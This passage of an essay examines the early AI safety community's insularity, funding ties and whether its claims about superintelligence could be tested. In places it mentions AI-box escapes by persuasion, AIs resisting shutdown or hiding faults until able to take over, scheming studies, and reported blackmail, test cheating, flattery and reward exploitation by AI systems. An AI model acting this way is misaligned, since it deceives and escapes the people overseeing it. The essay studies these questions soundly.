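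Another commenter, who wrote for both journals and forums, answered that few people in the community made that much effort. They also thought individuals would tend to publish too little even if they judged their own interests correctly, because most of the benefit of a clear paper goes to other people. It is also easy to feel you are making progress when a reviewer would quickly recognise your work as a repeat of something you had never read.

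Krueger's post is based on a few conversations, which he retold from memory to make a point, and none of the commenters offered a count. But the first answer he reported, that everyone worth talking to was already a colleague, almost defines an epistemic bubble. People inside one would naturally give that answer because they cannot know what they are missing.

### Money, friends and jobs

Researchers who avoid both universities and AI companies need donors. According to Ford, government agencies had little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field depended on money from people already worried about advanced AI, very often effective altruists. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. The same circle of donors paid for many of the programmes that trained new researchers, including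 MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors.

Ford's criticism of the field's closeness appeared in a publication that depends mainly on Coefficient Giving for funding. That is some evidence that the donor tolerates criticism. It also shows how hard it was by then to find anyone who knew the subject well and did not depend on the same donor.

Ford used METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to show how closely people in the field were connected. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. He later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and he is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. METR's staff included people from leading AI companies and from organisations linked to effective altruism.

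Friendship strengthened these ties. Ford wrote that almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area would have close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Some lived with, dated and talked online with only other members of the community. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, said this affects hiring because he had to investigate a stranger but could just message someone he knew.

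None of this is unusual in a small field. Academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples have finding jobs at the same university. The community was also tiny. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA*, an internal critique, cites 2019 estimates of about 2,300 highly engaged effective altruists, only some of whom worked on AI. Ford's sources generally thought people handled conflicts of interest in good faith.

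But a group acting in good faith can still converge on a few ideas. In a large field, someone whose proposal is rejected can usually try a funder with different opinions. If a handful of donors and their friends all think a line of research is unpromising, the researcher may have no other funder to try, and nobody finds out whether that judgment was right.

Ford's example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how an AI model produces its answers by studying its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and some grant-makers. Hendrycks was giving an opinion about motives, and the surge could also have had a good reason, since many people thought the method promising. Researchers who study how computers process language complained that the newcomers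 ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. The complaint about reinvention is easier to check, because one can look for the methods in earlier papers.

Readers of Ford's article replied that much of it was out of date. Commenters on Transformer said that most MATS researchers now published at major conferences and that recruiters advertised on LinkedIn. The British government's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants and received twice as many proposals worth funding as it could afford. One reader doubted that a fair comparison would find universities less insular. That reader was defending the field as it stood in 2025, but conceded much of the case about its earlier years, accepting that training programmes had at first recruited heavily among effective altruists and LessWrong readers because most people interested in the subject before ChatGPT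 came from those groups.

### An outside study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied the community from outside in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). Ahmed had noticed a tightly connected group at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and became more interested in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried began giving it large sums. She told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to understand how such a group reproduces its ideas and how those ideas reach the press and governments.

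According to the summary of the project by Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy, the researchers studied career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that the activities that build the community and those that produce its knowledge reinforce each other. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and moves on to the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends their spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. At each stage, the student gets information, friends, and career advice from the same people.

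That plausibly describes how someone could go from curiosity to a career without ever meeting an informed sceptic. But Ahmed and colleagues did not compare the community in depth with any other. A student of economics or particle physics also gets friends, teachers and job offers from the people whose theories they learn. The important difference is that a particle physicist's theories have to survive experiments.

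Some of what Ahmed told Hendrix suggests the community's boundaries were loose. She had met people in effective altruist clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's foundation to spend a term on research instead of teaching, and treated it like any other grant. An echo chamber in Nguyen's sense requires members to agree with its core beliefs, so it would not have accepted the people Ahmed met in effective altruist clothing.

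The study's route to publication was also rather closed. The editors of the special issue in which it appeared told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to find a journal. Earlier reviewers had complained that some were too negative or generalised too much. The editors found a willing journal and had the contributors review each other's papers, a process one editor called "supportive". This doesn't make the study wrong, but these critics had responded to unsympathetic reviewers much as AI safety researchers had, by finding more sympathetic ones.

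### How far apart were safety and ethics?

Another group of researchers, in AI ethics, concentrated on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination by automated systems. Some of them thought talk of extinction distracted people from those harms. Some people in AI safety, in turn, dismissed ethics research because they thought extinction mattered incomparably more.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers worked together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research. After they used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, 6,442 papers by 20,690 people remained. They classified the authors by the terms in their papers and drew a network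 connecting co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

In this network, 83.1% of the connections were between two people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than either because a connection between the fields counts against both of them separately but only once in the total. One can calculate from these figures that only about half of the connections would have been within a field if people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, so the separation was large.

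Roytburg and Miller also argued that very few people held the two fields together. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the fields. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the effect comes from some researchers having far more co-authors than others. Short chains between the fields were somewhat rarer than chance would suggest. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs from different fields, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

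The study is weaker evidence about the community around LessWrong. Many people who publish on reward hacking or similar subjects never belonged to it. The data begin in 2020 and leave out preprints and forum posts, where the community published most of its work. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, so the fields overlapped more than the main figure implies. Ethics researchers also kept to themselves almost as much as safety researchers did, so the numbers cannot show which side was avoiding the other.

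### What insiders thought

People within the field made many of the same complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety specialists whether the community had made any big mistakes, and eight said it was too insular. The question did not mention insularity, so their answers are stronger evidence than if they had agreed with a suggestion. However, the interviewer had not chosen the specialists at random, and warned that the other nine did not necessarily disagree.

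Two of the eight regretted the quarrel with AI ethics. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, thought the two fields often had the same goals, since trying to stop a language model from saying toxic things is one way to start aligning it. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two complained about the community's jargon, which can put off newcomers.

Another two said that people trained in mathematics and computing undervalued other subjects. Gillian Hadfield gave an example central to alignment. Technical researchers often assume that everyone shares a set of "human values" that an AI could learn, while social scientists tend to think that norms come from people's interactions and change with them. Long after the pandemic, many signs still told people to wear masks, though almost everyone knew that the rule no longer really applied, except perhaps in a hospital.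 A machine with a fixed list of rules would get this wrong. If Hadfield is right, the community worked for years on a badly posed version of its main problem, and a sociologist could have pointed this out at the start.

Ajeya Cotra criticised secrecy, especially at MIRI. Researchers there withheld results because they feared that sharing them would help companies build more powerful AI or encourage investment in it. Cotra took the secrecy as a sign that the results were not very good, because work that few people have seen has had little criticism and researchers with something impressive would be more tempted to share it.

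The first of these reasons is sound regardless of what MIRI had found. The second is weaker, because someone who believes a result could help destroy the world has a strong reason to resist the temptation. But outsiders couldn't tell whether MIRI was hiding important discoveries or had made none, so they could credit its unpublished work only out of deference. The interviews don't include MIRI's side because the interviewer approached some of its staff but none was available.

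### Was it a bubble or an echo chamber?

The early community looks mostly like a bubble, with some distrust of outsiders that varied from person to person. It began with a few people who found each other online, and it recruited through essays that appealed to similar readers. Hardly any university researchers applied to join, so nobody had to exclude them.

There is some evidence that the community distrusted outsiders. One commenter on *Publish or perish* blamed Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia" for setting back alignment research, including work unconnected to MIRI, because so many people had absorbed his attitude. Holly Elmore, interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She remembered people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that the field was less fun than it used to be. Researchers had to win the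 trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, even if they worked on alignment professionally.

But the community also gave serious critics a hearing. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky at length on a blog they shared, and Karnofsky published his case against funding the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. Unlike Limbaugh's listeners, who heard about his critics mainly from him, LessWrong's readers could read the community's critics directly and reply to them.

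On Nguyen's account, contact with outsiders should burst a bubble but not an echo chamber. When academics became interested in AI safety, many researchers in the community began working with them. About two years after Krueger's post, a commenter who agreed with it reported "significant movement" towards academic publishing. Members of an echo chamber would probably have been more suspicious of the academics.

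Academics' distrust of the community cut it off from criticism, much as the community's distrust of academics would have. According to Krueger, some established researchers looked at LessWrong and concluded that its members were very confident but knew almost nothing. People who think that about a group do not bother to correct it, and to the group's members their silence then looks like a lack of good objections.

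### Can isolation help?

Isolation can protect a good idea from being abandoned too early. Suppose three groups try a new research method that works 60% of the time, while the usual method works 50% of the time. Each group tries the new method five times and drops it unless it works at least three times. Any one group will drop it about 32% of the time. If the groups do not communicate, all three will drop it only about 3% of the time. If they pool their 15 attempts and drop the method unless it works at least eight times, they will all drop it about 21% of the time, and nobody will learn that it was better.

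But isolation can also keep bad ideas in use. If the new method works only 40% of the time, there is about a 68% chance that at least one of three isolated groups will keep using it, compared with 21% if they pool their results. The benefit of isolation also nearly disappears when evidence is plentiful, because with 51 attempts each, groups that pooled their results would wrongly drop the better method less than 1% of the time.

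Isolation is most useful when evidence is scarce at first and better tests later separate the good ideas that survived from the bad ones. Early AI safety fits this description in one respect. Most academics thought the danger from superintelligence was silly, and a community that cared more about their opinion might have given up the subject. The AI safety community kept the idea alive until people like Hinton and Bengio took it seriously. But for many years it had no tests that could expose its mistakes, so isolation protected good and bad ideas equally.

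The benefit also depends on having several groups that try different things. A community cut off from the mainstream can be full of disagreement or uniform. LessWrong's users were fairly uniform in background. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that 56.5% worked in computing, 67.1% were atheists and 63.9% accepted consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appeared, and highly rated users' votes counted for more. These rules kept out a lot of rubbish, but they also gave the people who already did well on the forum the most say over what others read.

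The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Of the 17 specialists interviewed, seven accepted, at least to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had looked for people with different opinions, though, and by 2023 the field was much larger and more varied than it had been ten years earlier. Before 2016, most of its members had learned the subject from Yudkowsky or Bostrom and posted their ideas where all the others would see them at once. They were isolated from outsiders but not from each other, which is close to the worst arrangement for keeping several rival ideas alive.

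### What the community missed

Nobody has measured how much the community's insularity held back its research. That would require knowing what the same people would have achieved with more outside contact, and there was no second community to compare them with. The best evidence is a few cases where outsiders already knew something useful.

One commenter on *Publish or perish* described LessWrong discussions about applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models. The commenter found them important and interesting, but said the participants wrote as though nobody had tried this before and apparently had no plan to show their work to anyone who had. The complaint about mechanistic interpretability is similar. Repeating old work wastes time, which is a serious problem by the researchers' own standards, since they believe they have very little of it.

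Insularity also made it easier for the community to read too much into its results. Transformer quotes researchers who examined recent studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Most of these studies came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed such systems were a danger. The critics compared these studies to research fifty years ago on teaching language to apes, in which enthusiastic scientists saw more in the animals' signs than was there. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk from scheming seriously.

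The community's isolation probably did little harm in the first few years. University researchers could have corrected particular mistakes about computing or economics, but most were unwilling to discuss superintelligence, and the rest had no more evidence about it than anyone else. The harm grew in the 2010s, as machine learning advanced and outsiders came to know more about the systems that might actually become dangerous. By then many members had spent years talking mainly to each other, and when Krueger asked some of them to write for a wider audience, they told him they didn't know how.

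## Could anything have shown the claims to be wrong?

A closed community can still discover its mistakes if events keep showing where it is wrong. Only a few of early AI safety's claims about superintelligence were unfalsifiable, although critics have often described them all that way. People could have tested some of the others at the time but mostly didn't. Some could not be tested until better machines existed, and some were worded so loosely that nobody could say what would count as a test.

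### Four kinds of untested claim

Yudkowsky's claim that a clever AI could talk its way out of confinement was partly testable from the start. He reported five AI-box sessions, which tested whether a person playing the AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Anyone could have run many more, with strangers as gatekeepers.

Instrumental convergence became testable only later. It implies, for example, that a capable AI will tend to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal, but before 2016 no AI system understood its own situation well enough to try. A theory can be untestable for a time without being bad science. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton gives the example of atoms, which for most of the theory's history were supposed to be far too small to detect. People were right to worry about this, but it would have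 been a mistake to class atomism with the all-pervading spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism.

The claim that there would be an intelligence explosion was testable in principle, but Yudkowsky did not state it precisely enough to test. An explosion too fast for people to react to could take an afternoon or two years, and he gave no way to measure how much an existing program gains from improving itself. If AI takes three years to go from matching people to far surpassing them, his supporters and his critics may both say they were right.

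Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that great intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal, is compatible with anything people are likely to observe. Even many kind superintelligences would not refute it, because an unkind one would still be possible. This does little harm if the thesis is used only to answer people who think a very intelligent machine must be good. It does more harm if readers take "possible" to mean "likely", because a claim about what is likely needs evidence about how people build AI.

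A claim can also become testable. No amount of good behaviour could refute the claim that a well-behaved AI may be waiting until it is strong enough to take over. But researchers could test it if they learned to read an AI's plans from its internal workings, or convinced the AI that it already had a chance to seize control.

### Karnofsky's demand for feedback

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute's arguments were too vague to rebut decisively. He was more worried about what would happen if someone acted on them.

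Karnofsky thought that even if the institute designed a Friendly AI with a formal argument that it was safe, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument, switching it on would lead to disaster more than 90% of the time. The proof or its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might misunderstand the world in a way that became apparent only after it had changed a great deal. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers still make such mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. He also thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and that switching on the AI would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment first.

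Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build advanced AI as a tool than as an agent, which would act on its own conclusions. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it compares possible routes and shows the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. He said people could experiment with a powerful tool and check its reasoning at each stage. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and that one paper it relied on included this assumption in its definition of AI.

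Karnofsky also thought the institute had avoided being tested. It wanted to work out how to make AI safe before anyone else could build it, but the only clear goals he could find were things like designing a new website. To get more demanding feedback, he suggested that the institute either win over impressive people who did not already agree with it or make something harmless and useful, preferably something people would pay for.

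The institute's supporters often implied that they were unusually rational. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he did not think they proved this, just as good essays about basketball don't show that the writer can play. He wanted to see successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. Without such evidence, he expected the institute to explain away disagreement as other people's irrationality, hire people who shared its assumptions, and trust its untested theories too much. He thought several of these things were already happening.

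This was a fair criticism, because the claim to superior rationality was testable in 2012. Members could have forecast ordinary events and compared their scores with other people's. But nobody could check Karnofsky's own figures either. He thought it more than 90% likely that disaster would follow in his imagined case, and more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or make no sense. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the first figure.

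### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft. He said he generally agreed with the complaints or thought the institute had failed to answer them clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. In a longer public reply, Muehlhauser listed improvements to the organisation and argued that its mission depended on fewer assumptions than Karnofsky supposed. He also said that a Friendly AI team would not commit blindly to one approach, and that part of its job would be to learn which research was likely to stay useful as AI changed.

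That is a sensible aim, but it does not provide the missing feedback, because the team would have to judge which research would stay useful and could not see the AI systems it was for. Several readers were disappointed with the reply. One said the institute was making an extraordinary claim about how well it could turn donations into safety, and so needed extraordinary evidence.

Yudkowsky answered that a claim is not improbable just because it would have large consequences. Global warming has enormous consequences, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat, so nobody should start by assuming that it won't. He was right about the logic, but the comparison helps the institute less than it seems to, because physicists had tested the physics behind the warming prediction in many other ways, while nobody had tested the theory that predicted an intelligence explosion.

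### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had come to think the risk from misaligned AI was real, and he explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had noticed that hardly any experts endorsed the institute's arguments. He inferred that experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state, and guessed that these concerned the difference between tools and agents.

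This belief, unlike the institute's theories, was easy to test. After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that most were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking silly. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. When it came out, it got a lot of favourable attention, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff at MIRI.

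He had also learned more about machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and this method seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Modern systems were much harder to inspect than he had expected.

His opinion of feedback loops changed less. He had once thought people rarely achieved much without them. He then looked at 100 claimed philanthropic successes for GiveWell, and many seemed to have had little feedback of the kind he expected. He was also impressed by research laboratories such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, which had little competition or accountability. Thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham impressed him too, because they came to support women's rights and the abolition of slavery by reasoning from simple principles, long before most people agreed.

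These examples are weaker than they look. Bell Labs had few competitors, but its engineers could see whether a device worked. Bentham's conclusions were moral, and we call them prescient because we share them. Karnofsky knew that people remember successful thinkers and forget the others, but he thought the effect was limited because many scientists had been right about several unrelated things.

In the same Open Philanthropy document, he said feedback loops were still powerful and that much of the effective altruism community gave them too little weight. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. He wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. He also mentioned that he now shared a house with someone closely connected to the community, though he thought this was a minor influence.

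What he had learned removed one good reason for doubting MIRI's theories, that experts secretly knew better. It did not test the theories themselves.

### Can a lack of alternatives support a theory?

Karnofsky took the danger more seriously partly because he had looked for good objections and found none. String theorists have used similar reasoning, often saying that their theory has no serious rival. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and tries to unite gravity with the rest of physics, but the effects that would test it directly are far beyond any present experiment.

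*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) shows when failing to find an alternative to a theory should raise confidence in it. Suppose scientists search long and hard for another theory that fits the data and fail. They are more likely to fail if few such theories exist, and if few exist, the one they have is more likely to be right. Under fairly mild assumptions, then, the failure makes the theory more probable, even if it has passed no test of its own. The proof requires only that people do not start out certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

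The weakness is that scientists may also fail to find rivals because the problem is too hard for them. In an example with invented numbers, a theory is equally likely to have few rivals or many. Its chance of being right is 60% if it has few and 10% if it has many, which makes 35% overall. If a search for rivals would fail 80% of the time when there are few and 20% of the time when there are many, a failed search raises the theory's chance of being right to 50%.

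If there is also an even chance that the problem is so hard that any search would fail, a failed search raises the theory's probability only from 35% to 40%, but raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 50% to 67%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledged that a failed search could be stronger evidence that the problem is hard than evidence for the theory, and that it is hard to prove otherwise in general.

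Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the argument could persuade only people who already accepted that a theory can gain support without tests. Tushar Menon argued that it makes a significant difference only if one chooses implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the probabilities it needs are reasonable in a successful research field. That defence would not have helped early AI safety, which had no record of successful theories.

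In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (Rovelli, 2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli accepted that scientists use such arguments to choose what to work on, but objected to treating them as a substitute for tests. A theory has no alternatives only under certain assumptions, which may be false. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, make different assumptions and also say their theory has no alternatives.

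Rovelli also pointed out that string theorists had wrongly predicted things such as new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. These failures did not refute string theory, because physicists could adjust it to fit. But they should still make the theory less credible, since success would have counted in its favor. One prominent string theorist nevertheless put the chance that it was right at 98.5%.

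Early AI safety could claim less of this kind of support than string theory could. The argument depends on a long, determined search for alternatives, and hardly anyone was looking for a different account of what superintelligent machines would do. The people best able to find one mostly ignored the question, as Karnofsky discovered. Their silence was poor evidence either that the institute was wrong or that no good objection existed.

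### What good behaviour by weak systems can show

Once people had AI systems to study, they began to argue about whether the systems' behaviour was evidence against the old theories. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first.

Suppose you think a pessimistic theory and an optimistic one are equally likely to be right. Under the pessimistic theory, today's AI has a 95% chance of behaving well in some test, because its developers trained it to be pleasant and it is too weak to gain by rebelling. Under the optimistic theory, the chance is 99%. If the AI behaves well, the probability that the pessimistic theory is right falls from 50% to 49%. If the chance of good behavior had been 95% under both theories, that probability would have stayed at 50%.

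Bad behaviour would be much more informative. It is five times as likely if the pessimistic theory is true, so seeing it would raise the theory's probability from 50% to 83%. Pessimists can therefore consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence against their theory and bad behaviour as strong evidence for it. This asymmetry is legitimate because bad behaviour should turn up in only 3% of such tests, so the rare large increases and frequent small decreases in probability cancel out on average.

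However, they need to give their figures before the test, because someone who chooses them afterwards can make any result look favourable. Evidence from good behaviour can also add up. A hundred good results would put the odds at about 62 to 1 against the pessimistic theory if the results were independent. But a hundred tests of the same model are far from independent, because one fact about its training could explain all the results.

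### The argument over MIRI's predictions

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, complained on LessWrong that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe they expected. Several of them seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. Barnett put it below 20%. He thought that anyone who understood AI well enough to be so confident of extinction should be able to predict something surprising that would happen beforehand, so that others could check their understanding.

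Yudkowsky had said that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps towards them. One reader gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. Another example was a strong chess program, which you can expect to beat you even though you cannot predict its moves.

Barnett accepted that this is sometimes true, but saw no reason to think it applied to AI. Chemists can predict the stable result of a reaction without knowing every step because they have strong theories and many observations. The chess example assumes that people and AI are playing one game that only one side can win, which is part of what MIRI needed to prove. Another reader pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky before it hits.

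Some predictions about endpoints are clearly reasonable. Leonardo da Vinci could see from birds that flight was possible, and someone defending MIRI compared this with inferring from human brains that superintelligence is possible. Barnett disputed the 80%, which the example of birds does not help justify. He did not dispute that superintelligence was possible or could be dangerous.

Kokotajlo objected to the word "unfalsifiable". In his view, falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If the theories that AI will and will not kill everyone make the same predictions until it is too late, each is as unfalsifiable as the other, so this is no reason to reject the pessimistic theory and keep the optimistic one. He thought people could still prefer one of them, but should say that they are relying on their prior beliefs.

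A reader replied that a claim and its negation are not always equally falsifiable, and compared "Jesus will come again" with "Jesus will not come again". His return tomorrow would refute the claim that he won't come, but another ordinary day would not refute the claim that he will. Kokotajlo answered that each ordinary day is still slight evidence that he won't. The reader called a claim falsifiable if an observation could contradict it outright, while Kokotajlo called it falsifiable if an observation could make it less likely relative to another claim. Kokotajlo's definition is more useful here, since a single observation rarely refutes a theory about AI.

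Another participant pointed out that if people become more confident because of something they observe, they must have been able to observe something that would have made them less confident. So if recent AI had made MIRI's researchers surer of their theory, the theory was falsifiable after all. One MIRI sympathiser replied that people can also learn by thinking, as mathematicians do. He had become more pessimistic partly because he kept finding flaws in other people's plans for alignment. He also predicted that there would continue to be no clear theory of alignment, but someone who thinks AI can be made safe without such a theory could make the same prediction.

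Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would call his views unfalsifiable too, since they were similar to MIRI's but less extreme. Barnett said he wouldn't, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next few years. So Barnett objected more to how MIRI had argued that AI might destroy humanity than to the idea itself. Kokotajlo agreed that some people worried about AI had done better than MIRI at making specific predictions, but he thought MIRI had done better than most public intellectuals.

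### When does untestability count against a claim?

Vojta Kovarik, who studies the theory of AI risk, asked for examples of true theories that people once could not have tested. In *When is "unfalsifiable implies false" incorrect?*, he imagined people who had spent their lives in an underground bunker. They would see things fall but never see objects attract each other, so Newton's theory of gravity would seem stranger than "things fall down" and no easier to check.

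Someone pointed out that they could check it in the bunker by measuring the tiny pull between heavy balls, as Henry Cavendish did in the eighteenth century. So a claim may look untestable only because nobody has thought of the right experiment. Kovarik conceded that the objection partly spoiled the example.

A better example concerned astronomers living about 100 billion years from now, when other galaxies will have moved too far away to be seen from ours. They would find all the matter they could see in one place and would have no way to discover that billions of similar galaxies exist, so their best evidence would lead them to the wrong conclusion.

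A claim isn't false just because nobody can test it, since nobody can test its denial either. Kovarik still thought untestability was often a useful warning, because people who want to protect a belief tend to make it untestable. Another reader suggested being suspicious of great confidence in a claim that nobody can check. By that standard, it was reasonable to say in 2008 that AI might cause human extinction, but saying that it almost certainly would needed much better support than anyone had.

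In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined why it is so hard to investigate the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether the claim is true. Testing it directly by experiment is a bad idea unless one is already confident that it is false, and even indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI.

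The alternative is to study a simplified model, but it must include whatever the argument depends on. A model with a stationary Moon, for example, can't be used to check whether a rocket will miss because the Moon moves. The usual argument about AI is that people will describe their values imperfectly, an AI will take apart its surroundings for resources, this will eventually kill everyone, and the AI will get around any restrictions.

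Kovarik and colleagues worked out what a model needs in order to check each step. Human welfare must be more than a label in the program, because a model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" can't show how hard it is to describe what people want. The AI must be able to take almost anything apart, which rules out most video games, and the model must include a possible outcome that represents human extinction. The AI must have some way round its restrictions, such as persuading people or copying itself. A rigorous proof would also require experts to work out the AI's best strategy, which is possible for simple games and some kinds of poker but not for anything like the real world.

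Each requirement seems to make the model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to analyse. Current scientific methods could then fail to detect a real danger. Kovarik and colleagues suggested this possibility but did not prove it. They also thought researchers might divide the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. Many of the early theories can be divided this way. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but people can test whether an AI exploits a badly stated goal, as when a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race.

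### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett returned to the subject with Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), which says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports an extreme conclusion with parables instead of evidence. Barnett and his colleagues run Mechanize, whose long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a strong interest in people not believing the book.

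The book's main claim is that current training methods will produce AI with alien preferences, which will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues asked what this theory predicted about weaker systems; they did not ask for an actual superintelligence as evidence. They said the theory was "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicted nothing about weaker systems.

Barnett and colleagues also argued that the evidence was against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its developers never trained it for, and as of November 2025 hardly anyone had caught an AI plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that one could doubt a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office in the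 same way. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

These two complaints are hard to reconcile, because good behavior by current AI can't count against a theory that predicts nothing about current AI. According to the essay, either Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their theory whenever new evidence arrives, or it was always too vague to exclude anything. If so, the fault is imprecision, which they could correct by saying what they would not expect to see.

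The comparison with cookies is also less convincing than it sounds. We know from long experience that people who share food are hardly ever poisoners, but nobody has any experience of superintelligent machines. Nor was the colleague trained repeatedly until he looked generous, as an AI can be. One LessWrong reader added that a current AI would gain nothing by trying to take over, because it could not yet survive without people. On that view, both theories predict good behaviour for now, so observing it can't show which is right.

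Yudkowsky and Soares did list some bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and flattery, which they took as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that these were all recognisably human faults. This was a better kind of argument, because it compared what two theories predict about behaviour people had actually seen. The LessWrong reader replied that several chatbots had developed a strange interest in spirals, which is hard to describe as human, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, since humans committed the Holocaust. Another reader objected that this was a different argument from the one in the book, because AI with dangerous human motives would be a serious problem but would not support the claim that AI will have alien ones.

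The most important disagreement is about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that engineers can test their methods only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues saw no reason to expect a sharp division between these two kinds of AI. They expected AI to pass through a stage in which it was hard to control but couldn't take over the world, like Microsoft, and in which people could notice problems and correct them. They pointed out that chatbots had already become much easier to control in this way.

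Gradual progress would provide more chances to learn. Those chances would be enough only if the worst faults showed up while the AI was still weak, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to hide them. Researchers can test part of that prediction by checking whether an AI behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

When a reader reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter found it hard to read in good faith because of their company, Mechanize. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if the two men decided the danger was small. A third called these ordinary salaries for the AI industry and said that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Both sides have something to lose by changing their minds. That is a reason to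 check their claims more carefully, but it doesn't show which side is right. Barnett had made much the same criticism before he had the company.

### What the chimpanzee experiments had that early AI safety lacked

Having something to test does not help much if the test can't separate the possible explanations. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace and his team taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, who produced strings of them that looked like simple sentences. When Terrace reviewed the videotapes, he found that Nim had often copied signs his teacher had just made. Nim would have signed plenty whether he had learned a language or was imitating people to get food, so Terrace had to look at who signed first to decide between the two explanations.

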